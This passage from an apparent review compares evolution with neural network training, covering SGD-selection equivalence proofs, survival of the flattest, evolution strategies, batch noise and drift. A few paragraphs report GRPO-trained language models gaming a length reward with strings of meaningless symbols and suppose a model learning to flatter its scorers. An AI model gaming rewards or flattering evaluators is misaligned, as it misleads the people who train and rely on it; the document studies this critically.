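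*Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) gives the fullest version of the equivalence so far. Grimmer criticizes each earlier attempt, arguing that the rule Whitelam and colleagues use for accepting mutations comes from physics and means little to a biologist, that the theorem of Kucharavy and colleagues covers only basic SGD, and that Frank's law classifies optimizers without showing which evolutionary process would produce them.

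Grimmer instead starts from a large asexual population and follows one lineage within it. The lineage's average genes move up the gradient of log fitness, multiplied by the lineage's own variance, plus noise of a specific size. To a first approximation,

noise variance = variance added by mutation − growth in the lineage's variance

If the amount of variation in a lineage stays constant, all the variation that mutation adds turns into random movement of the lineage's average. Grimmer proves that SGD and several relatives of Newton's method faithfully simulate asexual evolution once a programmer adds this random movement as noise. Adam, a widely used optimizer, also needs a change to its momentum.

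The noise in ordinary SGD comes from its batches and is not tied to a mutation rate. Grimmer's proof thus shows what engineers would have to add to training to make it evolve like a population. Even then, training would match only the evolution of organisms that do not exchange genes, whose fitness does not depend on their rivals' traits, and whose lineages vary only slightly.

### What very small mutations leave out

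Lande's equation contains the mean fitness of a population whose members differ from one another, whereas SGD uses the loss at a single setting of the weights. This difference disappears when the population has almost no spread, but selection can favor a flat optimum only because of that spread.

Imagine two bell-shaped fitness peaks. One has height 1 and width 1, and the other has height 0.8 and width 5. For a population centered on a peak, with a bell-shaped spread of its own,

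mean fitness = height × width / √(width² + spread²)

A population with a spread of 0.1 has a mean fitness of 0.995 on the tall peak and 0.80 on the broad one. A more varied population, with a spread of 1, does better on the broad peak (0.78) than on the tall one (0.71), because many of its members are on the sides of the tall peak, where fitness is lower. Evolution strategies, which score many perturbed copies of a network, can also detect this difference, but a gradient taken at one point can't.

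A follow-up by Whitelam shows how quickly the effect fades. In *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?* (Whitelam, 2026), a single network accepts a mutation only if the loss does not rise. The average change in loss per try is then roughly

−0.4 × σ × slope + 0.25 × σ² × total curvature

where σ is the size of the mutations and the total curvature adds up the curvature in every direction. The second term is the price of random sideways movement on a curved surface. Halving σ halves the progress but cuts that price to a quarter, so curvature drops out of the equation as mutations shrink.

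Whitelam trained a network of 241 weights by mutation and compared its average loss with that of gradient descent. The two losses agreed until the slope had fallen to about the mutation size σ times the sharpest curvature, then diverged. The equivalence thus fails near an optimum, where the slope is small and a difference between flat and sharp optima would have the most effect.

### The dispute over what the equivalence means

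Oly Sourbut published a proof of this kind on LessWrong. *Genes did misalignment first*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it as giving conditions under which the same inputs lead to the same outputs. In Sourbut's simplest model, a parent has two slightly mutated offspring and the fitter one is more likely to become the next parent, so the average step points up the fitness gradient. Sourbut lists the model's simplifications: the fitness of a given genome never changes, the genome is a fixed list of continuous numbers, mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction, and genes do not mix. A second, less formal model allows a large population that exchanges genes.

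A critic on the forum replied that Sourbut's result was not an equivalence. The noise in Sourbut's model is the same in every direction, whereas SGD's noise depends on the data. The two also differ in how the step size depends on the gradient. The critic added that the result was almost inevitable. If mutations are tiny and favor no direction, only the gradient can give the average step a direction, so nearly any trial-and-error method would count as gradient descent. Engineers also use SGD with fairly large steps, for which the proof does not hold.

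Sourbut conceded that the noise did not match, but considered the noise and step size minor details because practical optimizers alter both anyway. Very simple models have often taught people a lot about evolution, and in this one the steps point up the fitness gradient on average. That is a closer similarity than both processes searching locally and involving chance. The critic replied that whether a detail is minor depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw.

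The critic has the stronger argument about robustness, because the size of mutations and the shape of the noise determine whether selection favors a flat optimum. People also often use the analogy to argue that selecting for systems that achieve something does not always produce systems that want it. That conclusion depends less on such details, and Sourbut never thought it needed a proof like this one. For more specific predictions, Sourbut expected direct evidence about AI systems to usually matter more than the analogy.

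### Blind and directed variation

Mutations occur whether or not they would help, so biologists call variation blind. Gradient descent computes which direction reduces the loss before it changes the weights. This difference grows with the number of weights.

Kucharavy and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a random step points within a chosen angle of the gradient. For an angle of 30 degrees, the chance is one in six with two weights, about one in 3,500 with ten, and about one in 10³¹ with a hundred. They conclude that it is unrealistic to expect a random step to come this close to the gradient with more than a hundred weights, and even small modern networks have thousands.

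Blind search can still train networks, because a step can help without pointing close to the gradient. Networks usually have many more weights than they need, so many different changes improve them. SGD's own steps also vary widely in direction. In a digit-reading network with about 10,000 weights, Kucharavy and colleagues found that steps from different batches of four images were most often about 80 degrees apart, which is close to unrelated. They then trained a similar network by trying 20 random changes at a time and keeping the best. After 800 rounds, it read more than 60% of digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. That score is modest for an easy task, but the search could not have reached it if only steps close to the gradient improved the network.

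Whitelam estimates the cost of working blind:

slowdown compared with gradient descent ≈ 2π × (total curvature / largest curvature)

If the loss surface curves equally in all directions, a network with a million weights learns about six million times more slowly by mutation than by gradient descent. But real networks have a few sharply curved directions and a great many nearly flat ones. If the curvatures fall off as 1, 1/2^1.3, 1/3^1.3 and so on, which is at the steep end of what researchers have measured, the slowdown levels off at a factor of about 25 as the number of weights grows. At the shallow end, with an exponent of 0.8, the factor is about 470 for a million weights. Whitelam calls this a scaling argument, because it assumes a simple bowl-shaped surface that real networks may not have.

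Blind search therefore works best on networks that already tolerate most random changes. This tolerance is intrinsic robustness. It comes from the structure of the network and its task, so a network trained by gradient descent can have it too.

But random mutation also puts pressure on a design that gradient descent does not. In a network with a million weights, a mutation that lowers the loss moves the weights about 0.8σ along the gradient and about 1,000σ sideways. If the loss surface curves sharply in many of those sideways directions, most mutations do harm. Otwinowski and LaMont make the same point about a population on a narrow ridge, where a random mutation will probably fall off the edge. Organisms are exposed to this harm in every generation. Gradient descent does not change the weights at random to find a direction, so any similar pressure has to come from elsewhere in training,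 such as batch noise.

### The genome bottleneck

The human genome can hold at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, according to *Lost in translation*. A common, conservative estimate for the brain's wiring is 10¹⁴ bits, roughly 17,000 times as much, so the genome cannot list the connections one by one. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) describes the usual explanation, which is that genes encode compact rules for growing a brain and experience then adjusts the connections.

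Gradient descent has far more storage to work with than natural selection does. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times the capacity of the genome.

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this difference affects what kind of mind each process produces. Early humans did better if others saw them as good friends. A genome is too small to hold a complete guide to when deception is safe, and genes that make someone a real friend achieve the same result more simply. Selection therefore favored general dispositions such as honesty and friendship. Gradient descent can store huge numbers of conversational patterns in a model, so a simple disposition that covers them all is less necessary. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that Llama 3.1 is mostly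 a vast collection of fairly shallow, heavily overlapping patterns.

They call this a wild guess about 2024 models and add that 2025 models already seemed less shallow. They also acknowledge that training is somewhat biased toward simple solutions, and that selection can sometimes find deeper tricks because it can change how an organism develops, while gradient descent adjusts weights within a fixed architecture.

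A vast collection of patterns is different from the hedged collection of heuristics that DragonGod expects from deep learning, though the two sound alike. A system that stores a separate response for each familiar situation could fail badly in an unfamiliar one, which would make it a narrowly optimized design. A simple rule may do slightly worse in familiar cases but still work in new ones. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the small genome gives organisms a source of environmental robustness that is much weaker in AI training.

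Their argument applies better to inborn drives than to everything a brain does. Adults also store enormous numbers of specific patterns that they learned during their lives, which the genome does not have to encode. A fair comparison would be between a trained network and an experienced adult, with the genome limiting only what the adult started with.

Researchers have begun to test the effect of the bottleneck in artificial networks. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) used artificial networks to study how a simple genome can specify a circuit that works with almost no learning, such as the one a young spider uses to build a web. The review *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes two methods of compression. In one, a small "genomic" network calculates the weights of a much larger network, much as molecules on the surface of neurons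 help determine which of them connect. In the other, the small network gives a range of likely values for each weight, and the computer draws the weight from that range. The review reports that both methods help networks generalize and transfer what they have learned to new tasks.

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) compares directly trained networks with networks whose weights come from a small generating network. Both performed equally well on a short-term memory task and a parity task (telling whether a count is odd or even), but the generated weights were far more compressible.

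This supports part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Direct training produced complicated weights even though much simpler ones would have worked, so its bias toward simplicity was weaker than the bottleneck's. But performance was equal, so the extra complexity did no visible harm on these tasks, and the paper on the 2026 experiment describes robustness only as a potential benefit of compression. Both tasks are also tiny compared with learning to deal with other people, so they provide little evidence about whether a bottleneck produces honesty or friendship.

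The bottleneck comes from how genes encode a brain. Selection can operate without one, as when a computer mutates a network's weights directly, and engineers can build one into a network without imitating evolution. Language models normally have nothing comparable, so any robustness that animals owe to their small genomes is not a reason to expect the same of a language model.

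## Does noise in training favor robust designs as mutation does?

When mutations are frequent, an organism that copies itself slowly but tolerates mutations can displace a faster, more fragile one. Biologists call this survival of the flattest, because the winner's fitness peak is lower but flatter than the loser's. In AI training, noise comes from SGD's random choice of batches and from evolution strategies (ES), which deliberately add random numbers to the weights. This noise can also favor flat designs if it is large enough and training penalizes designs whose performance it harms.

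### Survival of the flattest

Suppose a type of organism makes w copies of itself per generation, and each copy carries U new mutations on average. A share ν of these mutations is harmless, and any other mutation kills the copy. The average number of deadly mutations per copy is then U(1 − ν). If mutations strike independently, a copy escapes all the deadly ones with probability exp(−U(1 − ν)), so

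effective growth = w × exp(−U(1 − ν))

In *Evolution of mutational robustness*, Wilke and Adami (2003) also calculate the growth rate as the speed of copying times the share of offspring that survive.

Compare a fast, fragile type (w = 2.0, ν = 0.2) with a slow, sturdy one (w = 1.5, ν = 0.8). At one mutation per ten copies, the fast type multiplies by 1.85 each generation and the sturdy type by 1.47. At one mutation per copy, the figures are 0.90 and 1.23, so the fast type dwindles while the sturdy one keeps growing. The two are level when

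U = ln(2.0 / 1.5) / (0.8 − 0.2) ≈ 0.48

The mutation rates of real viruses lie on both sides of this value. *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* (Comas, Moya and González-Candelas, 2005) lists estimates of 1.07 mutations per copy for vesicular stomatitis virus and 0.81 for poliovirus, but only 0.03 to 0.43 for four retroviruses, including HIV. At one mutation per thousand copies, complete immunity to mutation would make up for only a 0.1% loss in copying speed.

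Claus Wilke and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2001 with digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves with errors and compete for processing time. From each of 40 ancestors, they started two populations in the same environment, one with four times the mutation rate of the other. After 1,000 generations, the programs that had evolved at the lower mutation rate tended to copy themselves faster. The researchers then had the two programs compete in each of the 12 pairs with the largest differences in speed. The faster program was at least 50% faster in every pair and more than ten times as fast in two, but in all 12 pairs it lost to the slower one once the mutation rate was high enough.

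Programs that evolve at high mutation rates become sturdier even when experimenters fix the programs' length. According to Wilke and Adami, this seems to happen because the code evolves to be more fault-tolerant, which can mean gaining redundancy and losing highly optimized functions. These programs count as hedged designs because they trade speed for the ability to keep working after damage.

A robust type can also start from a single mutant. Wilke and Adami report that even a slow-copying mutant has a chance of taking over whenever the strain descended from it would outgrow the current one. The mutant's own copying speed has little effect on that chance.

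Comas and colleagues repeated the contests with the same 12 pairs and confirmed the switch under the original conditions. But Wilke's team had given each pair the same starting priorities for processing time in every contest. When Comas and colleagues drew those priorities at random, the mutation rate at which the slower program began to win rose on average from about 1.4 to 2.0 mutations per copy. In one pair this threshold fell from 3.5 to 0.5, and another showed no clear pattern. Since RNA viruses have about one mutation per copy or fewer, Comas and colleagues doubted that these thresholds applied to them. Two years later, Sanjuán and colleagues saw a slower virus beat a faster one, but only after a chemical had raised the mutation rate.

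Flat types can also lose at high mutation rates. In a simulation in *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, steep types beat flat ones with a comparable overall replication rate in every contest but one. In the exception, the steep type was close to the highest mutation rate it could survive.

As with Fisher's modifier genes, drift swamps the advantage in a small population. If two types copy themselves equally fast, the sturdier one has an advantage of about U times the difference in ν, so sturdiness spreads reliably only if

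population size × U × difference in ν

is well above 1. With one mutation per thousand copies and a difference of 0.6, that takes many more than 1,700 individuals. The P450 enzymes that evolved one variant at a time had no chance of meeting this condition.

Small populations can lose a tall, narrow peak without any selection for flatness. Aston, Channon and colleagues (2013), in *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size*, simulated populations on a landscape with one narrow peak and one lower, broader peak. Smaller populations lost the narrow peak at lower mutation rates, most noticeably when they had 100 members or fewer. But in the simulations of organisms with two copies of each gene, chance also moved populations of fewer than 50 off the broad peak in roughly 70% or more of runs.

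The flattest type is not always worth having, either. In *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest*, Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011) treat the effect as ordinary natural selection acting on copying speed times robustness. In one of their examples, a sequence of 20 letters copies itself five times as fast as any of its mutants. Nearly all further errors in a mutant produce another mutant that copies equally well, so once the error rate passes about 8% per letter, the slower mutants displace the original. A neural network that gave the same answer to every question could likewise withstand a lot of damage to its weights.

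### How noise penalizes sharp optima

The same tradeoff appears when someone adds noise to a network's weights. Let f(θ) be the reward that a network earns with weights θ. Make many copies, add a random number of typical size σ to every weight in each copy, and average their rewards. Close to θ, the reward surface is roughly a slope plus a curve. The slope has no effect on the average, because steps up and down it are equally likely. The curve does have an effect, because at a peak the reward falls whichever way a weight moves. What remains is

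average reward ≈ f(θ) + (σ²/2) × total curvature

The total curvature is the trace of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. This trace is negative at a peak, so the copies' average reward is lower than the original's, and the gap is larger for a sharper peak.

Suppose one network scores 100 and has a total curvature of −200,000, while another scores 95 and has a total curvature of −20,000. With σ = 0.01, copies of the first average 90 and copies of the second average 94, so the flatter network does better. With σ = 0.001, the averages are 99.9 and just under 95, so the sharper network does better. The noise level σ plays the role of the mutation rate in organisms. When σ is tiny, the penalty for curvature nearly disappears, as it does when mutations are very small.

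ES optimizes this average directly. In each round, it makes many noisy copies of the network, scores them, and moves the original weights toward the copies that scored well and away from those that scored badly. The version commonly used for neural networks keeps σ fixed, so it cannot protect a sensitive weight by adding less noise to it and has to find weights that tolerate the noise.

Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, illustrated the consequences on surfaces with two weights. One surface has a ring of high reward around a small hole where the reward is zero. With noise of σ = 0.16, ES settled in the middle of the hole, because most of the noisy copies landed on the ring. With smaller noise, it moved to the ring's inner edge. On another surface, reward rises along a path that steadily narrows. Ordinary gradient-following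 followed the path to the end, but ES with large noise stopped early because too many copies fell off the sides.

In both cases the average over the copies was good, but the network at the center was worse than it could have been. Engineers usually want a single network at the end of training, and a process that optimizes the average can leave them with a poor one. Similarly, the individual that looks fittest in a population may belong to a lineage that is being outcompeted.

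*Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* (Shvartzman and Ram, 2024) also combined evolution with ordinary training. Each of 1,000 networks learned by gradient descent to read handwritten digits and to copy the 100-bit code that specified its own architecture. Copying errors served as mutations, and networks that read digits better had more offspring. Over 6,000 generations, the share of mutations that were lethal fell, which Shvartzman and Ram interpret as survival of the flattest. Offspring inherited the code but learned their weights from scratch, so selection made the code more robust to mutation, but the experiment does not show whether the trained weights were robust.

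### The simulated walker

Lehman and colleagues then tried a harder problem, making a simulated humanoid robot walk quickly without wasting energy. A network with about 167,000 weights controlled the robot. They trained this network in three ways, each time to a reward of about 6,000, and compared how well the trained networks tolerated noise.

ES used noise of σ = 0.02. A genetic algorithm started each generation with about 12,500 mutated networks, kept the best 5% and mutated them again. Its mutations were about one-ninth as large (σ = 0.00224), because larger ones ruined so many networks that the population stopped improving. The third method, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), is a gradient-based form of RL that adds no noise to the weights.

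To measure robustness, the researchers made 1,000 noisy copies of each finished network and divided the median reward of the copies by the reward of the original. A score of 0.5 means that a typical copy earned half the original's reward. They tested ten networks from each method. The ES networks scored highest, as the curvature formula predicts. Unexpectedly, the TRPO networks scored higher than those from the genetic algorithm, even when the TRPO networks received the large noise and the genetic algorithm's networks received only the small noise they had evolved with.

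Of the three, the genetic algorithm is the most like natural selection, yet it produced the most fragile networks. Its smaller mutations explain part of this, since noise nine times smaller exerts about 80 times less pressure against curvature. Its harsh selection may explain more. When only the top 5% survive, each survivor leaves about 20 offspring on average, and only one of them has to succeed for the line to continue. A fragile parent with 19 ruined offspring and one excellent one can therefore do better than a robust parent with 20 good ones. The formula for survival of the flattest instead counts every surviving offspring.

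Why TRPO did so well is less clear, and Lehman and colleagues left the question for later work. TRPO networks may become robust as a side effect of training. TRPO varies the robot's movements at random while it learns, so a gait that collapses after one slightly wrong movement earns little reward. A gait that tolerates such errors may also tolerate those caused by altered weights. This would be congruent robustness, like that of cells whose protection against heat also protects them from mutations.

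In a reply, *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences*, Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues (2019) questioned whether ES is special. Finite differences is an older method that estimates a gradient by changing the weights slightly and measuring how much the score changes. They proved that the two methods give nearly the same direction when a network has many weights.

The proof uses the fact that, when n is large, adding random noise of size σ to each of n weights almost always moves the network a total distance close to σ√n. For the walker, that distance is about 8.2, with a typical variation of 0.014, so the noisy copies lie on a thin spherical shell around the original. In two dimensions the distances vary much more relative to their average, so Raisbeck and colleagues argue that surfaces like the ring are a poor guide to large networks. They also suspect that ES works well mainly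 because it approximates the ordinary gradient.

But their proof compares ES with a version of finite differences that uses noise of the same size. If the noise is large, both methods follow the gradient of the average and should avoid sharp peaks. Raisbeck and colleagues acknowledge that this shared gradient matches the ordinary one only when σ is small. The walker experiment suggests that a σ of 0.02 was not small, because noise of that size did much more harm to the TRPO networks than to the ES networks. Given the proof, researchers should credit the robustness to the size of the noise rather than to the ES method, but the measurement still stands.

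### Evolution strategies in language models

The walker's network was tiny by current standards, and for years researchers assumed that ES would not work with billions of weights. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used it to train every weight in language models with up to 8 billion weights. They needed just 30 noisy copies per round, while Lehman's team had run 10,000 trials per round for the walker.

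The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qiu and colleagues compared ES with two common forms of RL, PPO and GRPO, and gave every method the same number of training examples to score. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved by each of five of the seven models. The GRPO figures are for the better of two settings for each model.

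| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

ES scored higher than the RL methods with all seven models, although the researchers tuned the RL settings for each model and used the same ES settings for all of them. These scores show that ES can train language models well, but they do not measure how the models respond to damage.

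A second experiment is more relevant to robustness. Qiu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight Qwen model to give concise answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer, so a wrong answer of the right length received the full reward. Models trained with GRPO sometimes scored well by producing short strings of meaningless symbols. A strong enough penalty for departing from the original model's behavior prevented this. Models trained with ES, without any such penalty, received similar rewards and did not produce these strings in any run (four at each of two noise levels).

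Qiu and colleagues attribute this to ES averaging reward over noisy copies of the weights. If a trick works only at one exact setting of the weights, most noisy copies will fail at it, so their average reward will be low. ES should therefore not learn the trick, while RL, which improves a single setting, may. If this is right, noise in the weights protects against one kind of narrow optimization.

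However, the experiment does not isolate this explanation. In ES, each noisy copy always chose its most likely next word, whereas GRPO drew words at random, which gave it many chances to find a rewarding symbol by chance. Qiu and colleagues mention this as another possible cause. At its lower noise level, ES also changed the model's behavior less than GRPO did, scoring 0.27 on their measure of change, while the GRPO settings averaged between 0.86 and 1.59. A model that stays close to its original behavior, for whatever reason, is less likely to start writing nonsense.

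A better test would reduce σ gradually while keeping everything else the same. If the averaging protects the model, the tricks should appear once the noise is too small to disrupt them. Qiu and colleagues report results at σ = 0.001 and 0.0015, which are too close together to reveal such a threshold, and they say their explanation of why ES and RL behave differently still lacks direct evidence. With only 30 copies per round, chance may also move the weights in directions that the reward does not control.

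Even if the explanation is correct, it covers only fragile tricks. Suppose a model learns to flatter the people who score it, and thousands of slightly different models would flatter them equally well. The noisy copies would all earn high rewards, so ES would favor the trick.

### Batch noise

Developers train most language models with gradients, so the most common source of noise is the random choice of data in each batch. Many researchers think this noise moves networks toward flat optima.

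Yang, Tang and Tu (2022), in *Stochastic gradient descent introduces an effective landscape-dependent regularization favoring flat solutions*, explain the mechanism with a valley. Let x be the position along the valley and y the position across it, and let

loss = ½ × steepness(x) × y²

The loss is zero everywhere on the valley floor, where y = 0, but the walls are steeper in some places than in others. Gradient descent without noise stops wherever it first reaches the floor. Batch noise keeps pushing the network up the walls, where the loss also slopes down along the valley toward the place with gentler walls. After each push, gradient descent therefore moves the network slightly toward that place.

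The noise in SGD is also strongest in sharp directions, where it has the most effect. Yang and colleagues treat each batch's loss surface as a slightly shifted copy of the overall surface. A small shift hardly changes the gradient in a flat direction but changes it a lot in a sharp one.

In a further model, the valley floor was tilted slightly so that the lowest loss and the flattest spot were in different places. The outcome depended on the step size multiplied by the variation between batches. When this product was small, SGD settled at the lowest loss. Above a threshold, it moved toward flatter spots even though the loss there was a little higher. With too much noise, it never settled. Organisms show a similar sequence as the mutation rate rises. At low rates the fastest-reproducing type wins, at higher rates the type on the flattest fitness peak wins, and at very high rates the population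 can't stay on any peak.

Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, calculated how sharp an optimum can be before SGD leaves it. Their measure of sharpness is the square root of the sum of the squared curvatures, and the limit is

sharpness ≤ √(batch size / alignment) / step size

The alignment term describes how strongly the noise concentrates in sharp directions. In the convolutional networks tested, which are used for images, it was close to 1. With a step size of 0.1 and batches of 100 examples, the limit on sharpness is then 100. Either cutting the batches to 25 examples or doubling the step size halves the limit to 50. If an optimum is sharper than the limit, SGD escapes from it exponentially fast. The limit does not depend on how many weights the network has.

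Batch noise therefore partly plays the role of mutation in AI training, but it removes a few very sharp directions and largely leaves the many mild ones alone. Noise that is equally strong in every direction, like the mutations in simple models of evolution, penalizes the total curvature. Consider a network with one sharp direction of curvature 100 and 10,000 mild directions of curvature 0.01 each. The mild directions contribute half of the total curvature, so mutation penalizes them together as much as the sharp one. By the measure of Wu and colleagues, the network's sharpness is 100.005, and the mild directions add only 0.005 of that.

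Training noise can also die away, whereas organisms keep mutating however well adapted they are. Wu and colleagues found that the size of batch noise is proportional to the loss. If a network fits every training example perfectly, no batch changes it and the noise stops. The network leaves a sharp optimum only because any small disturbance raises the loss, which brings the noise back.

The calculation assumes that the network can fit all its training data perfectly and that the loss squares the errors. Neither assumption holds for language models in pretraining, because they cannot predict every next word and their loss depends on the probability they gave to the correct word. Developers also use very large batches, which weaken the noise, and optimizers more complicated than SGD. The tendency toward flat optima is well supported for image networks, but the formula can't predict how flat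 an optimum a large language model will reach.

### Flat networks and unfamiliar inputs

Most users care more about how a network handles unfamiliar inputs than how it handles damaged weights. Yang and colleagues cite several studies in which flatter networks did better on new data. Kucharavy and colleagues tested this connection on a small digit-recognition network and found that it held for only one kind of change.

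Researchers compared a network in a flat optimum with two in sharper ones. They trained all three on eight of the ten digits and then introduced the other two. The flat network performed better when the researchers corrupted 10%, 25% or 50% of the image and its features. But it did no better on the new digits, and it did not learn them any faster once the researchers allowed for its better performance on the old ones.

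Kucharavy and colleagues attribute flatness to redundancy. A flat network recognizes each digit from several overlapping features, so it can still read a damaged image when some of those features are missing. Recognizing an unfamiliar digit requires features the network has never learned, so spare copies of the old ones don't help. Similarly, a second copy of a gene protects an organism against the loss of the first but doesn't let it digest a new food.

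The comparison does not isolate the effect of flatness. To obtain a flat optimum, the researchers trained the network on batches of four images instead of 128 and also used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. They applied dropout to the input images as well, so the flat network was trained on damaged images. That may explain its resistance to corruption better than flatness does. Dropout is also closer to mutation than batch noise is, because it damages the network at random and training then favors whatever still works.

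Flatness is also hard to measure because networks that behave identically can differ in it. Take a tiny network whose output is a × b × input. The settings a = 1, b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 give the same output for every input. If noise of size 0.1 is added to both weights, the product a × b typically changes by about 0.14 in the first case and by about 1 in the second, so the second network looks about seven times as fragile. Large networks allow similar rescaling, and Kucharavy and colleagues cite work showing that sharp optima can generalize well. Some researchers adjust their measures for the size of the weights. Without such a correction, a difference in flatness between two networks may reflect only how they store the same behavior.

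### Damage to language models

Researchers can also test a trained model's robustness directly by disabling parts of it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed an attention layer from a language model that was recalling facts. Attention layers combine information from different words. After the removal, a later attention layer often compensated by contributing more to the right answer. Some of the last layers normally reduce the probability of the model's most likely word, and they did so less than usual.

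The developers had trained this model without dropout, so its ability to compensate cannot have come from training with parts missing. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation in several families of models when they removed single attention heads, the smaller units that make up an attention layer. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied a lot from one input to the next, and sometimes it more than made up for the loss.

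Part of the repair happened because a language model rescales its internal signal to a standard size just before it produces its output. If one component's contribution disappears, the signal shrinks, and the rescaling amplifies what is left. This robustness is intrinsic, like that of the enzyme chains, because it follows from how the model is built.

Other damage can make a model useless. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that setting just one of a model's billions of weights to zero could do this. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of words its prediction is spread across, rose about a thousandfold, and its accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell to the level of guessing. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights did far less harm.

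The same kind of model can therefore survive losing a whole layer but fail after losing a single weight. Tests with random damage would almost never reveal this weakness, because deleting one weight at random from a model with 7 billion has only a one in 7 billion chance of hitting a particular one. A model can tolerate random damage very well on average, while an attacker or an unlucky hardware fault could still disable it with a single change.

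Survival of the flattest would not remove such a weak point either. Suppose each copy of the model lost one weight at random, and only this one weight was essential. The share of harmless deletions, ν, would be one part in 7 billion below 1, and a version without the weak point would have an advantage of the same size. Drift would outweigh that advantage in any population of fewer than several billion models.

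## What do drift and population size change, and does AI training have a population?

Drift limits how finely selection can tune any trait. In a population of N organisms, a fitness difference much smaller than 1/N has almost no effect on which variant spreads, because luck in surviving and reproducing outweighs it. An organism that falls short of the best possible design may be hedged against varied conditions, or selection may have been too weak to improve it further. Ordinary training also involves chance, but it changes a single network, so there is no population for drift to act on.

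### The limit that drift sets

Suppose one organism in a population of 100 carries a new mutation that makes no difference to fitness. Each organism is equally likely to become the ancestor of the whole future population, so the mutation takes over with a probability of 1%. If the mutation changes fitness by a fraction s, a standard formula from the geneticist Motoo Kimura gives, for asexual organisms,

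chance of taking over = (1 − exp(−2s)) / (1 − exp(−2Ns))

In a population of 100, a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% has a 1.1% chance of taking over, and one that lowers fitness by the same amount has a 0.9% chance. In a population of 10,000, the helpful mutation is about 20 times as likely to take over as a neutral one, while the harmful mutation has about four chances in a trillion.

N in this formula is the effective population size, the size of an idealized population in which chance matters as much as it does in the real one. It is usually smaller than the actual number of individuals, for instance because a few of them leave most of the offspring.

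Suppose a slightly better enzyme would raise an animal's fitness by one part in 100,000. In an effective population of 10,000, selection cannot reliably spread or keep the better version, so most animals may carry a slightly worse one. A biologist could then spend a long time looking for a hidden benefit that doesn't exist. But the spare ribosomes of *E. coli* lower the cell's top speed by about 15%, a disadvantage too large for drift to preserve for long except in a tiny population.

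Over long periods, drift and selection settle into a balance. If mutations are rare and reversible, the share of time that a population spends at each genotype (each possible set of genes) is proportional to

exp(2N × log fitness)

as *Mount Fuji's stubby peak* states for the standard model of a finite population. Sella and Hirsh, and separately Berg and coworkers, noticed that this has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution, the physicists' rule for how often a system at a given temperature is in each of its possible states. *Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations* explains the correspondence: population size plays the role of inverse temperature, and log fitness plays the role of minus energy. A small population is "hot" and wanders widely, while a large one is "cold" and settles near the best genotype.

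Drift matters because mediocre genotypes usually far outnumber excellent ones. Suppose one genotype is perfect and 1,000 others are each 1% less fit. A population of 100 spends about 14% as much time at each lesser genotype as at the perfect one, but 135 times as much at all of them combined, so it is at the perfect genotype less than 1% of the time. A population of about 345 splits its time equally between the perfect genotype and the rest, and a population of 1,000 spends nearly all its time at the perfect one. The lesser genotypes prevail in the small population only because there are so many of them, and they need not protect the organism against anything.

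### Robustness without selection for it

Drift can also leave a small population with an unusually robust design. *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations* (LaBar and Adami, 2017) begins with a model of two fitness peaks. A population reaches the higher peak through two mutations that each raise fitness slightly, and the lower peak through a single mutation with a large benefit.

On the higher peak, a harmful mutation can undo one of the small steps. The loss is slight, so in a small population it can spread by chance. On the lower peak, a harmful mutation undoes the whole climb, and selection removes it even when the population is small. LaBar and Adami therefore call the higher peak drift-fragile and the lower one drift-robust. In their model,

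time on fragile peak / time on robust peak = κ × exp(2ε(N − 1))

Here ε is the difference in fitness between the peaks. κ is the share of mutations that are beneficial divided by their average benefit, and the model takes it to be less than 1. A small κ means that a population which has to gain two helpful mutations, and keep both against a stream of harmful ones, is at a large disadvantage to one that needs a single mutation. The population spends equal time on the two peaks when the ratio is 1, which gives a critical size of

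Ncrit = 1 + ln(1/κ) / (2ε)

With κ = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the critical population size, Ncrit, is about 231. A population of 100 spends about 14 times as long on the robust peak as on the fragile one, even though the robust peak is 1% lower. A population of 1,000 spends nearly all its time on the fragile peak. If the robust peak is 10% lower, the critical size drops to 24, so only very small populations favor it. Dividing the fragile peak into five smaller steps raises the original critical size from 231 to about 922.

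The researchers then tested the idea on digital organisms in a system called Avida. Each new program replaces a randomly chosen one, which causes drift. They ran 100 populations of 100 programs and 100 populations of 10,000 programs for 100,000 generations, and took the most common program from each population. Median fitness reached 2.05 times the ancestor's in the large populations and 1.85 times in the small ones. They also made every possible single mutation to each of these programs. The table gives the median share of mutations of each kind.

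| Effect of the mutation | Populations of 100 | Populations of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| None | 40% | 26% |
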